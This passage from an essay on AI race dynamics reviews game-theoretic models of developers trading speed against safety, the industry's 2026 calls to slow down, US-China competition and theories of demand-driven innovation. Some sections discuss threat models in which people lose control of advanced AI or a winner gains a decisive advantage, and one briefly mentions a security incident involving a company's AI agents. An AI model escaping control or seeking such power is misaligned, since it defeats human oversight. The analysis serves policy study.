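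Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong's model, in which a tie is the most dangerous position. In their model, a laggard can be more dangerous before it catches up, if it badly wants to avoid losing and its technology is good enough to give it a chance. It gambles on a system it barely understands. Once it catches up, it takes less risk because it can get the same performance from a system it understands better. A laggard that is far behind or doesn't much mind losing won't gamble. The two models differ partly because only the winner can cause a disaster in Armstrong's, while in Stafford's the laggard can cause one too.

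### Do more competitors make the race worse?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, the companies put more of them into speed, and the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

When the number of companies passes a certain threshold, they all keep racing even though each expects to be worse off than if nobody built AGI. For example, suppose a company loses 10 in a disaster and gains 20 by winning. If five equal companies race and the risk of disaster is 30 percent, each expects 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10, or −0.2. But a company that drops out still suffers if the other four cause a disaster. If their race carries a 28 percent risk, the company that drops out expects −2.8, so it does better by staying in. Dziuda explains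 in a University of Chicago article about the research, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

When there are fewer companies than the critical number, giving each one more computing power or other resources lowers the danger, because the companies spend enough of the extra on safety, but above that number more resources increase the danger. A government that restricted chips in a market with only two or three companies might therefore do harm. It is hard to say whether the real industry is above or below the critical number, because that depends on what AGI would be worth and how likely a disaster is.

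One of the three researchers, Polborn, had reached a different result a year earlier in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), which models rivals for a prize who choose how much shared danger to create. In that model, adding players beyond the second makes everyone less reckless. Armstrong's result also has an exception, for teams that know only their own capability. Models therefore commonly, but not reliably, predict that extra competitors do harm.

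Gan's model quantifies how the number of companies affects the race. It covers the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Reaching the more advanced AI early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would ruin all of the companies.

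| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, if speed didn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, chosen for the companies' joint benefit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

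To get these results, Gan compares the benefit of one more month of delay with its cost. The benefit is a fall in the *cumulative hazard* H, which adds up the danger over the whole period. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is again 2.718, so a hazard of 1.39 means a chance of 75 percent. A common rule keeps adding months until the next one would lower H by only 0.0025, which is the monthly rate r at which the companies discount later profits. A racing company stops much sooner, when the next month would lower H by

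Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the companies have at stake. With three companies, the formula gives 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. The first term is three times r, because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the second comes from the contest for the prize. When the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a fall in H of about 0.083 lowers that chance by roughly 2 percentage points.

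The row for three racing companies is an input rather than a prediction. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three companies would spend exactly half their computing power on capability. The model does produce the difference between that row and the common rule, and it implies that impatience and shared danger could not explain such a fast race by themselves. Gan is careful about how much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule the contest explains, since the share depends on which cause is removed first. It is 91 percent if the contest is removed first, but only 39 percent if the other cause is.

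### Can rivals slow down without a treaty?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit itself to caution, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, if one slows down slightly, the others also slow down when the prize is worth more than three times what a company keeps anyway, but speed up when it is worth less. Even when the others slow down, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all three.

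The companies in these models commit to a pace and can't change it in response to a rival. By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, and the firms risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that research.

Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 20 percent a year at full speed, and by 10 percent if both slowed to the pace of safety research. Together they do better by slowing down if a race would carry a constant risk of disaster above about 10 percent a year. But each firm also has to resist taking the lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race if the risk is low, and that restraint is the only equilibrium if it is high. In between, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, much as in a stag hunt.

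Restraint works because a firm that moves ahead gains little. Its rival races to catch up, and the leader faces more danger the further it gets ahead of safety research. Restraint also requires the firms to see each other's progress. If a firm can hide its best models until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. So openness helps in this model, whereas it usually hurts in Armstrong's, where teams can use what they learn about a rival to undercut it but can't reward it for holding back.

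Gan also supposes full openness, with every company immediately publishing its findings about capability. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research adds to a danger that all of them face in full, so they slow down as much as they would under the common rule. This is surprising because many people expect open publication to speed up AI. Gan accepts that the result depends on complete and instant publication. If companies delayed or kept some research private, they would start competing again to some extent. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings.

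### What do the models leave out?

**The size of the prize.** In Armstrong's model, the winner's prize is fixed. Arbel and Tokson argue that the prize shrinks if rivals can copy the winner's work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the winner's advantage, W, vary. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so W plays the same role as enmity in Armstrong's model. If W is 0.1, a country that improves its chance of winning by 20 percentage points gains at most 0.02. It would lose more than that if the chance of disaster rose by 5 points, so self-interest can favour a moratorium.

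Companies could also narrow the difference between winning and losing the race by promising to share extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such a promise using Armstrong's model, in which a smaller difference means lower enmity.

Armstrong's model and the RAND model both assume a single winner. Armstrong's race ends when one team builds an AI, and the RAND model allows exactly one country to succeed. Arbel and Tokson's objection that the AI race has no finish line applies to both. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that the winner could completely dominate the losers, the outcome that makes coming second so frightening. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no finish line and firms earn profits throughout, which may better describe companies that already sell AI.

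In 2017, commenters on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about Armstrong's paper, suggested adding a government to the model. *To regulate or not* (2019) takes a step towards this by examining when unsafe development would spread among competitors and do harm. Safe developers give up some of their payoff, while unsafe ones move faster but risk setting themselves back. Gan's common rule shows what a regulator might achieve, but it assumes that every company obeys and requires a delay of more than four years. If the rule could delay companies by at most 12 months, it would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

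In Armstrong's model, every precaution lowers a team's score. But Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, or making AI do what people intend.

Customer demand for reliable products could greatly reduce the risk in Armstrong's model. If the score were changed so that safety up to 0.5 raised it and only safety beyond that lowered it, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 could choose a safety level of 0.7. The chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 30 percent.

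The remaining 30 percent is the difficult part, because customers notice if a model makes up facts but can't easily tell whether it would behave badly in a situation that has never arisen. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

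### Do the developers want to win?

In several models, the race follows almost directly from what the modeller assumes the players want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma between two countries by giving each a payoff equal to its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The dilemma is built into this payoff because it leaves out safety, so a country that slows down to be safer always scores lower, whatever its rival does.

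*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating the risk of catastrophe as the same for both sides. The risk then cancels out of their calculations, leaving only the fear of coming second. This assumption is reasonable if somebody is certain to build AGI. If both sides could still decide not to, the risk doesn't cancel out, because a pause would avoid the catastrophe.

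Armstrong's model at least lets the wish to win vary. The leader chooses a safety level of d/e because at that level the rival no longer wants to overtake, so the enmity that matters is the rival's. If the leader has an enmity of 1 and a rival 0.2 behind has an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. Similarly, if the United States led and China's government didn't much mind coming second, as some of the evidence about its plans suggests, China would put little pressure on American safety. American companies would still face pressure from one another. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of danger can be an equilibrium, so the others' good intentions may not help.

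The models also assume that all players calculate in the same way. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game from an earlier experiment in which two companies race for nine rounds on average. In each round, a company chooses between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5, and every unsafe step raises the chance that it loses everything it has earned. People's choices varied more than those of AI language models, which tended toward extremes. People playing a short game have far less at stake than the head of an AI company, but their differences are a reason to doubt that every developer would follow a single equilibrium strategy.

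## Are AI developers compelled to race?

Many people who build AI say competition leaves them little choice about how fast they build it. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 of them. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. But they wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

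The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI research. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause", but the companies want the option of slowing down later.

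In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no developer had solved safety well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. By that evening, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed with him (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

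The US government disagreed. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the week between the two essays. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports his remark alongside the companies' warnings. Bessent was making the same kind of claim about China that the companies were making about one another.

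### Unwilling or unable?

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a comment on the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A company that is unwilling to stop may still be able to. If slowing down would bankrupt it, the company is close to being compelled to race. If it would survive but lose its lead, its managers can choose to accept that loss. And if slowing down alone would do no good because rivals would build the same dangerous systems, that is a reason to seek an agreement.

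Pachocki's essay is mostly about keeping a lead. Around 2017, OpenAI's researchers saw that more computing power reliably gave better results, and they sought far more of it than they had planned because they believed this was "the only way for us to be at the frontier". He gives the same reason for OpenAI's work on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The extra computing power and this work were necessary only for a company that wanted to be at the frontier, much as Winner's office had to reorganise its clerks only if it wanted to keep its punched-card machine. Pachocki adds that OpenAI wanted to influence the effects of AGI. A company that falls behind may well have less say, though people also influence AI from governments and universities.

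OpenAI chooses among several directions even at the frontier. Pachocki thinks its models could get better at mathematical research with more attention, but the company gives priority to self-improvement and to automating alignment research. In the commentary *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes him to mean that developers can steer progress and have so far mostly steered it towards self-improvement. OpenAI similarly wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

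### Did anyone have to start these companies?

Several of these companies exist because someone thought an existing developer needed a rival. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The two founded OpenAI with others that year. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to build AI more carefully. In March 2023 Musk signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and started xAI the same year. By then Google was hurrying to release a chatbot to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

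Each founder could reasonably say that AI was coming anyway, a belief so common in the industry that Martin calls it "collective fatalism". But this belief justifies starting another company only if the founders also believe that they will do the work better than others and that their good influence will outweigh the extra pressure they put on everyone else.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for a "race to the top". He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others will compete on safety too. Some evidence suggests that this works. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar policy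 that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. However, the policies are voluntary and the companies can rewrite them.

Anthropic has become one of OpenAI's main competitors. According to Curi and colleagues, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding a company makes the race more dangerous.

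Anthropic's founders had a choice about whether to develop AI, though it is hard to tell whether the company has made AI safer on balance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) remembers being haunted by the question of whether to work in the field at all, so he evidently thought he could have stayed out. He also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

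### What would slowing down cost a company?

A developer that slows down may lose customers, who can often switch to a better model within days. It may also lose researchers who want to work on the most advanced systems, and disappoint investors, whose expectations are high. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy.

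But Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and Karpf thought it was winning the race. A company in that position can withstand a delay better than one in fifth place and losing money. So the pressure is probably weakest on some of the companies whose heads complained about it, though a lead of a few months is not much protection.

OpenAI's experience suggests how much a developer loses from a short delay. After a serious security incident involving its own AI agents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios also reported in August that OpenAI was delaying its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of cybersecurity risks. The company released the model on 3 September and postponed its stock-market listing the following week.

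OpenAI kept its place among the leaders despite all this. On 8 September it revealed an unreleased model that was more powerful than Astra and had just solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A leading company can therefore stop part of its work for a while and recover.

However, the pause may have slowed research very little. Fortune reports that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that on the day Pachocki called for a slowdown, OpenAI also reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person. Postponing the listing didn't slow research either, since a private company can train models as fast as a public one if it has the money.

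Pachocki promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he expects voluntary slowdowns to become common. His promise implies that he thinks the company has a choice despite competition. The promise would be harder to keep if OpenAI had fallen behind, and the events of 2026 didn't test whether the company would keep it in that position.

### Do the warnings serve the companies' interests?

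David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit the companies, or an election-season trick. But this challenge can't show who is sincere, because neither a company that honestly fears its rivals nor one that is bluffing will slow down alone.

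The companies do have something to gain. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be their only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to make the most advanced AI illegal. A general slowdown might also preserve Anthropic's lead while it was selling shares. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes a common suspicion that large companies write such letters to keep competitors out, but calls it "a charge, not a proven motive".

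The suspicion is stronger in China. Huxiu's commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We must not be scared by Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes", 2026) argues that a country that is behind and slows down will never catch up. It says outside audits and compulsory standards would entrench the leaders' advantage in law. It also accuses Pachocki of contradicting himself by saying both that developers need smarter models quickly to defend against dangerous AI and that everyone should slow down. It predicts that developers will build the smarter models but won't slow down. This is a little unfair to Pachocki, who writes that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. But the prediction is reasonable, because a company can always find another danger to defend against.

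Some of the people giving warnings have harmed their own interests by doing so. Coxon left his job, and AI shares fell after the company heads spoke. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Few companies would choose to advertise their product with such a warning, although a cynic could reply that it makes the product sound powerful.

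Lobbying is better evidence of what a company wants than its public statements. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out that technology companies have often called for one thing while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite. A company that supports a binding law covering itself has given up more than one that publishes an essay. Amodei wants governments to require every frontier developer to admit outside evaluators, which would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. A smaller company might find these evaluations harder to afford, so the proposal could be both sincere and good for Anthropic's business. Lawmakers can examine whether the rule would work without settling Amodei's motives.

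### What do outside experts expect from the race?

People outside the leading companies are also worried about competition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts conducted in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their ratings. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush to develop and release AI to gain an advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe systems.

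The experts rated the likely severity of each risk over the next five years from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Assuming organisations and governments took no further precautions, they gave competitive dynamics an average of 3.49, level with AI systems' dangerous capabilities as the highest score. They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 16.6 percent for competition (margin of error 12.0 to 21.6 percent) and 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities.

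"Catastrophic" is a broad category here. It includes more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005. The figures are averages of personal judgments, which nobody can check against a record of past AI catastrophes.

The experts then considered a future in which people took practical precautions. They still gave five risks, including dangerous capabilities, inequality and the concentration of power, a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophe. They put the chance for competitive dynamics between 5 and 10 percent. So they thought the damage from competition was serious but that people could reduce it. This counts somewhat against the idea that competition leaves developers no choice, although getting rivals to adopt precautions is harder than imagining them in a survey.

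The survey also suggests why developers may race faster than the public would like. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but held developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. A company that releases an unsafe model bears only part of any resulting harm.

### The case for a national race

Bessent's argument is about competition between countries. If China were to pull ahead in AI, he said, "then nothing else matters". Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He wrote that the leading country might be able to disable an enemy's forces by hacking, build armies of robots and perhaps stop nuclear missiles. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme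 to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists four assumptions this argument requires: that developers can build AGI soon; that whoever controls it alone would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to dominate the world; that a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage; and that a rival is already racing or is likely to start.

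Three further points strengthen the case. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so getting it earlier would do good. Researchers may need advanced models to learn how to make advanced models safe, in which case waiting wouldn't help them much. If AI starts to improve itself, a small lead could quickly become a large one. Pachocki would add that countries need powerful AI to defend their computer networks against other people's AI.

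Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that AI which does exactly what its owner wants is still dangerous. Its owner could use it to seize power, or a rival that expected to lose could start a war to prevent this. Better models alone can't settle such matters, which require laws and treaties that take time to negotiate. Racing would also make much safety research less useful. Many researchers test models for dangerous abilities, but there is little point in discovering that a model is too dangerous to release if the company has to release it anyway.

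The winner of an AI race might not dominate anyone. Suppose AI passes through 30 levels of capability. A country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but be unable to do much to one at level 29. To get a decisive advantage, a country would have to build a large lead and keep it while its rivals tried to steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

### Would racing make the other side race?

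Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how these objections change a country's choice. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to one country, but they are illustrative and show only its order of preference.

| Outcome | Case for racing | After the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

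In the first column, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, it does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but better by racing if its rival races. The objections in the table therefore don't make restraint the better choice.

The missing step is that one country's choice affects the other's. Suppose the American government thinks China is 90 percent likely to race if America does. With the numbers in the second column, racing is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.2, to America. Holding back is worth 3 if China also holds back and 0 if China races, so holding back is the better choice if China is more than 40 percent likely to hold back when America does. With the numbers in the first column, China would have to be more than about 73 percent likely to do so.

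The dispute depends heavily on how China would respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an American race could provoke a Chinese one. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain, as Bessent sounded, that its rival will race whatever happens.

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race into three: America might lose, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of AI. War is a particular worry because a rival's AI capabilities are hard to measure. In 1961 satellite photographs corrected American estimates of Soviet missiles, but photographs can't show what an AI model can do. Each side might therefore go into a war expecting to win. A country that feared AI could find its missile submarines might also feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons early in a crisis. James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures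 that protect such weapons, but a government might still act on the belief that it could.

The danger of losing control weakens the case for racing in another way. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why people who think AI could become strong enough to outweigh armies, factories and alliances assume that the United States would still control it. He thinks Amodei and others assert the danger of a Chinese lead more than they demonstrate it, because they rarely say what the lead would be in, how large it would be or how long it would last.

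Some writers would rather deter a race than win it, by having countries threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. They would start with cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but might also lead to war. The threat would probably stop working eventually, since better methods may let developers train dangerous models without large data centres that an enemy can find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put more hope in agreements that each side can verify and that punish cheating.

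### How much could America slow down?

Bessent's argument would rule out a long pause more clearly than a short delay. Amodei himself accepts a version of this argument. *2028*, which his company Anthropic published in May 2026, called it essential for America and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. In September he wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them.

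If American developers are eight months ahead, they can delay development by up to eight months to work on safety before China catches up. Once they have used up that lead, they would have to rebuild it before they could delay again. Amodei would like an extra year or two. China's best models were some months behind the American ones in late 2026, so an agreement among democracies alone would probably not provide that much time.

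American developers may have more room to slow down for safety than it seems. Some Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of American ones, so if American developers slowed down, they would have less to copy. They might catch up but be unable to pull ahead at the same speed. America also has more computing power than China, by about ten to one in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. If safety work took up a tenth of America's computing power, it would still have nine times as much as China. Computing power isn't the only factor, but with that advantage, careful testing alone seems unlikely to lose America the race.

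The Trump administration had already accepted some delay. In June 2026 Trump signed an order giving the government 30 days to review the most powerful American models before release (Philstar, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials admitted in private that they couldn't leave AI entirely alone, although the administration publicly opposed new rules. That summer, fearing cyberattacks, they had improvised restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. So the administration's real position was that America could wait weeks but not months, and it didn't explain where the limit lay.

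### What came of the calls to slow down

Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, and then proposed that democracies seek an agreement with China. China's first response was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for its Foreign Ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would serve nobody's interests, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Trump also refused to slow down, saying that America was leading China and that "I want to keep it that way".

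The two governments kept talking, however. Trump had discussed cooperation on AI safety during a visit to Beijing in the spring. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. Such a promise could prevent a terrible mistake, but it wouldn't slow AI development.

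On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Google stayed out even though Hassabis had said in September that Amodei's essay pointed the right way.

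Anthropic carried out the first part of Amodei's plan. It announced in October that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the kind of access an employee has. OpenAI made similar agreements with four organisations the next month, a small success for the race to the top. These evaluators can tell the public what they find, with some redactions, but they can't stop a company from training a model.

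AI companies kept competing on products as before, even though the industry had agreed to slow down. By 18 November Google had released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. Releases are an imperfect measure of pace, because a new model may only be a cheaper version of one the company already has, but customers would have seen little sign of a slowdown.

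In the same month, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that they relied on California's law against unfair business practices and cited the company leaders' own warnings. If the non-profits won, all five companies would have to stop together, so none would fall behind the others, though Chinese companies could continue.

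On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff also debated whether to keep future models inside the companies. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal wouldn't make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold back. Keeping AI models secret could also make restraint harder, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model rivals hold back only if they can see each other's progress.

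### Compulsion, coordination or preference?

For the companies, the race looks mainly like a coordination problem. Their leaders say they would slow down if the others did, and OpenAI has shown that a leading company can survive a short pause. But no company has stopped trying to stay at the frontier, and if one held back, the others could still build dangerous systems. The companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, either. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging", and competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

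The US government could solve much of the problem at home by setting one limit for every company in the country. Its improvised restrictions in the summer show that it can act when officials are frightened enough. By December it had chosen not to set a general limit, even though the heads of four leading developers had supported a slower pace. That choice is closer to a preference for racing than a compulsion, though it rests on a fear of China that is probably sincere among many officials.

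Nobody has tested that fear by offering China a limit that both countries could check. Philstar reports Anthropic's warning that developers can hide AI training far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, so China might cheat. A deal that froze every country at its present level would also leave China behind for good, so the Chinese government would have little reason to accept it. A limit on how far AI systems may develop their own successors, the main concern of the July statement, might have a better chance. It would restrict the American companies first, because they are the closest to building systems that can do this.

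## Does AI development follow human need?

AI developers could be racing one another and still be building what people need, just as two bakers who race to open first each morning still sell bread that people want to eat. Economists have long argued about a wider version of this question, which is whether inventors respond mostly to what buyers want or to what science has just made possible.

### Demand pull and technology push

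*Demand pull* is the theory that the prospect of sales decides which inventions people make. The economist Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case for it in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He counted American patents on railway equipment and found that they rose and fell with the railways' spending on equipment, usually a little later. Patents on horseshoes increased while Americans were using more horses and declined after they switched to cars and tractors, though inventors may still have had ideas for new horseshoes.

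*Technology push* is the theory that knowledge comes first and people find uses for it afterwards. When Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, his assistant joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Over the next few decades, surgeons, telephone companies and supermarkets found many uses for it.

Schmookler's pattern seems to be real, but it isn't the whole explanation. Scherer's *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982) tested it with patents from the 1970s and found a weaker link between investment and invention than Schmookler had. Invention also depended on how much new science each industry had to work with.

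Other researchers had gone further than Schmookler, concluding from studies of individual companies that market demand was the dominant influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, objected that these researchers used "demand" too loosely to test anything. One of the studies, covering 567 innovations in five industries, traced 45 percent of them to the market, 30 percent to problems in production and 21 percent to technical opportunities. Counting production problems as demand would raise demand's share to three-quarters, but a factory manager may want a faster lathe even when customers want the same things as before.

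In economics, demand means how much people would buy at each price. Suppose a café's customers would buy 100 coffees a day at $4 and 200 at $2. If a better machine lets the café cut its price from $4 to $2, sales double, although nobody wants coffee more than before. Someone who looked only at sales would credit demand for an increase that the machine caused. Mowery and Rosenberg thought "need" was an even worse guide, because people need so many things that a researcher can find some need behind any product that sold.

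*A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) reviewed eight studies from this debate and found that their results depended largely on how the researchers had set up the question. Dafoe noticed much the same about historians who study one invention and those who compare whole societies.

### Can companies choose which demand to meet?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson present a theory of directed innovation in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that companies can steer innovation towards replacing workers or towards helping them, and that neither science nor the market determines which.

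They mainly object to machines that replace people without doing the work much better. Suppose a cashier costs a shop $20 an hour and a self-checkout machine does the same work for $19. Replacing the cashier saves the shop $1 an hour, while the cashier loses $20 an hour. Prices hardly fall, so customers have little extra to spend elsewhere and few new jobs appear. By contrast, a tool that helped an electrician diagnose faults she couldn't previously repair would make her work more valuable.

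Acemoglu and Johnson partly blame the beliefs of technology leaders, who often judge a system by how well it imitates a person. Taxes also contribute. In 2020 Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated that the United States taxed wages at more than 25 percent but equipment and software at 10 percent or less. A company can therefore save money by installing a machine that costs more, before tax, than the worker it replaces.

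Mechanize's founders would reply that a company that keeps its workers will lose to one that replaces them. If replacing a $20-an-hour cashier saves $1 an hour, the shift to machines could take a long time, and a change in taxes could reverse it. But if the machine costs 50 cents an hour, the shop saves $19.50, and few governments would impose a tax large enough to cancel that. Acemoglu and Johnson's argument is therefore most convincing for AI that is expensive or mediocre.

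### What do people pay for?

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold in a year. Early in 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

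These are prices for answering test questions, and Roodman and Bye warn against reading them as exact. One reader commented that finished work also needs retries and a person to check the result, so its cost has probably fallen more slowly. Another pointed out that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss.

Use has grown as prices have fallen. OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* ("ChatGPT passes 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying users"). Roughly one user in twelve pays. OpenAI's annualized sales were about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's were about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic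 Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*.

People and companies wouldn't spend $130 billion a year on AI if they found it useless. But some of the growth may come from the large fall in price, which would raise sales even if nobody wanted AI more than before. So the growth shows that there is demand for AI, but not that the demand came before the development.

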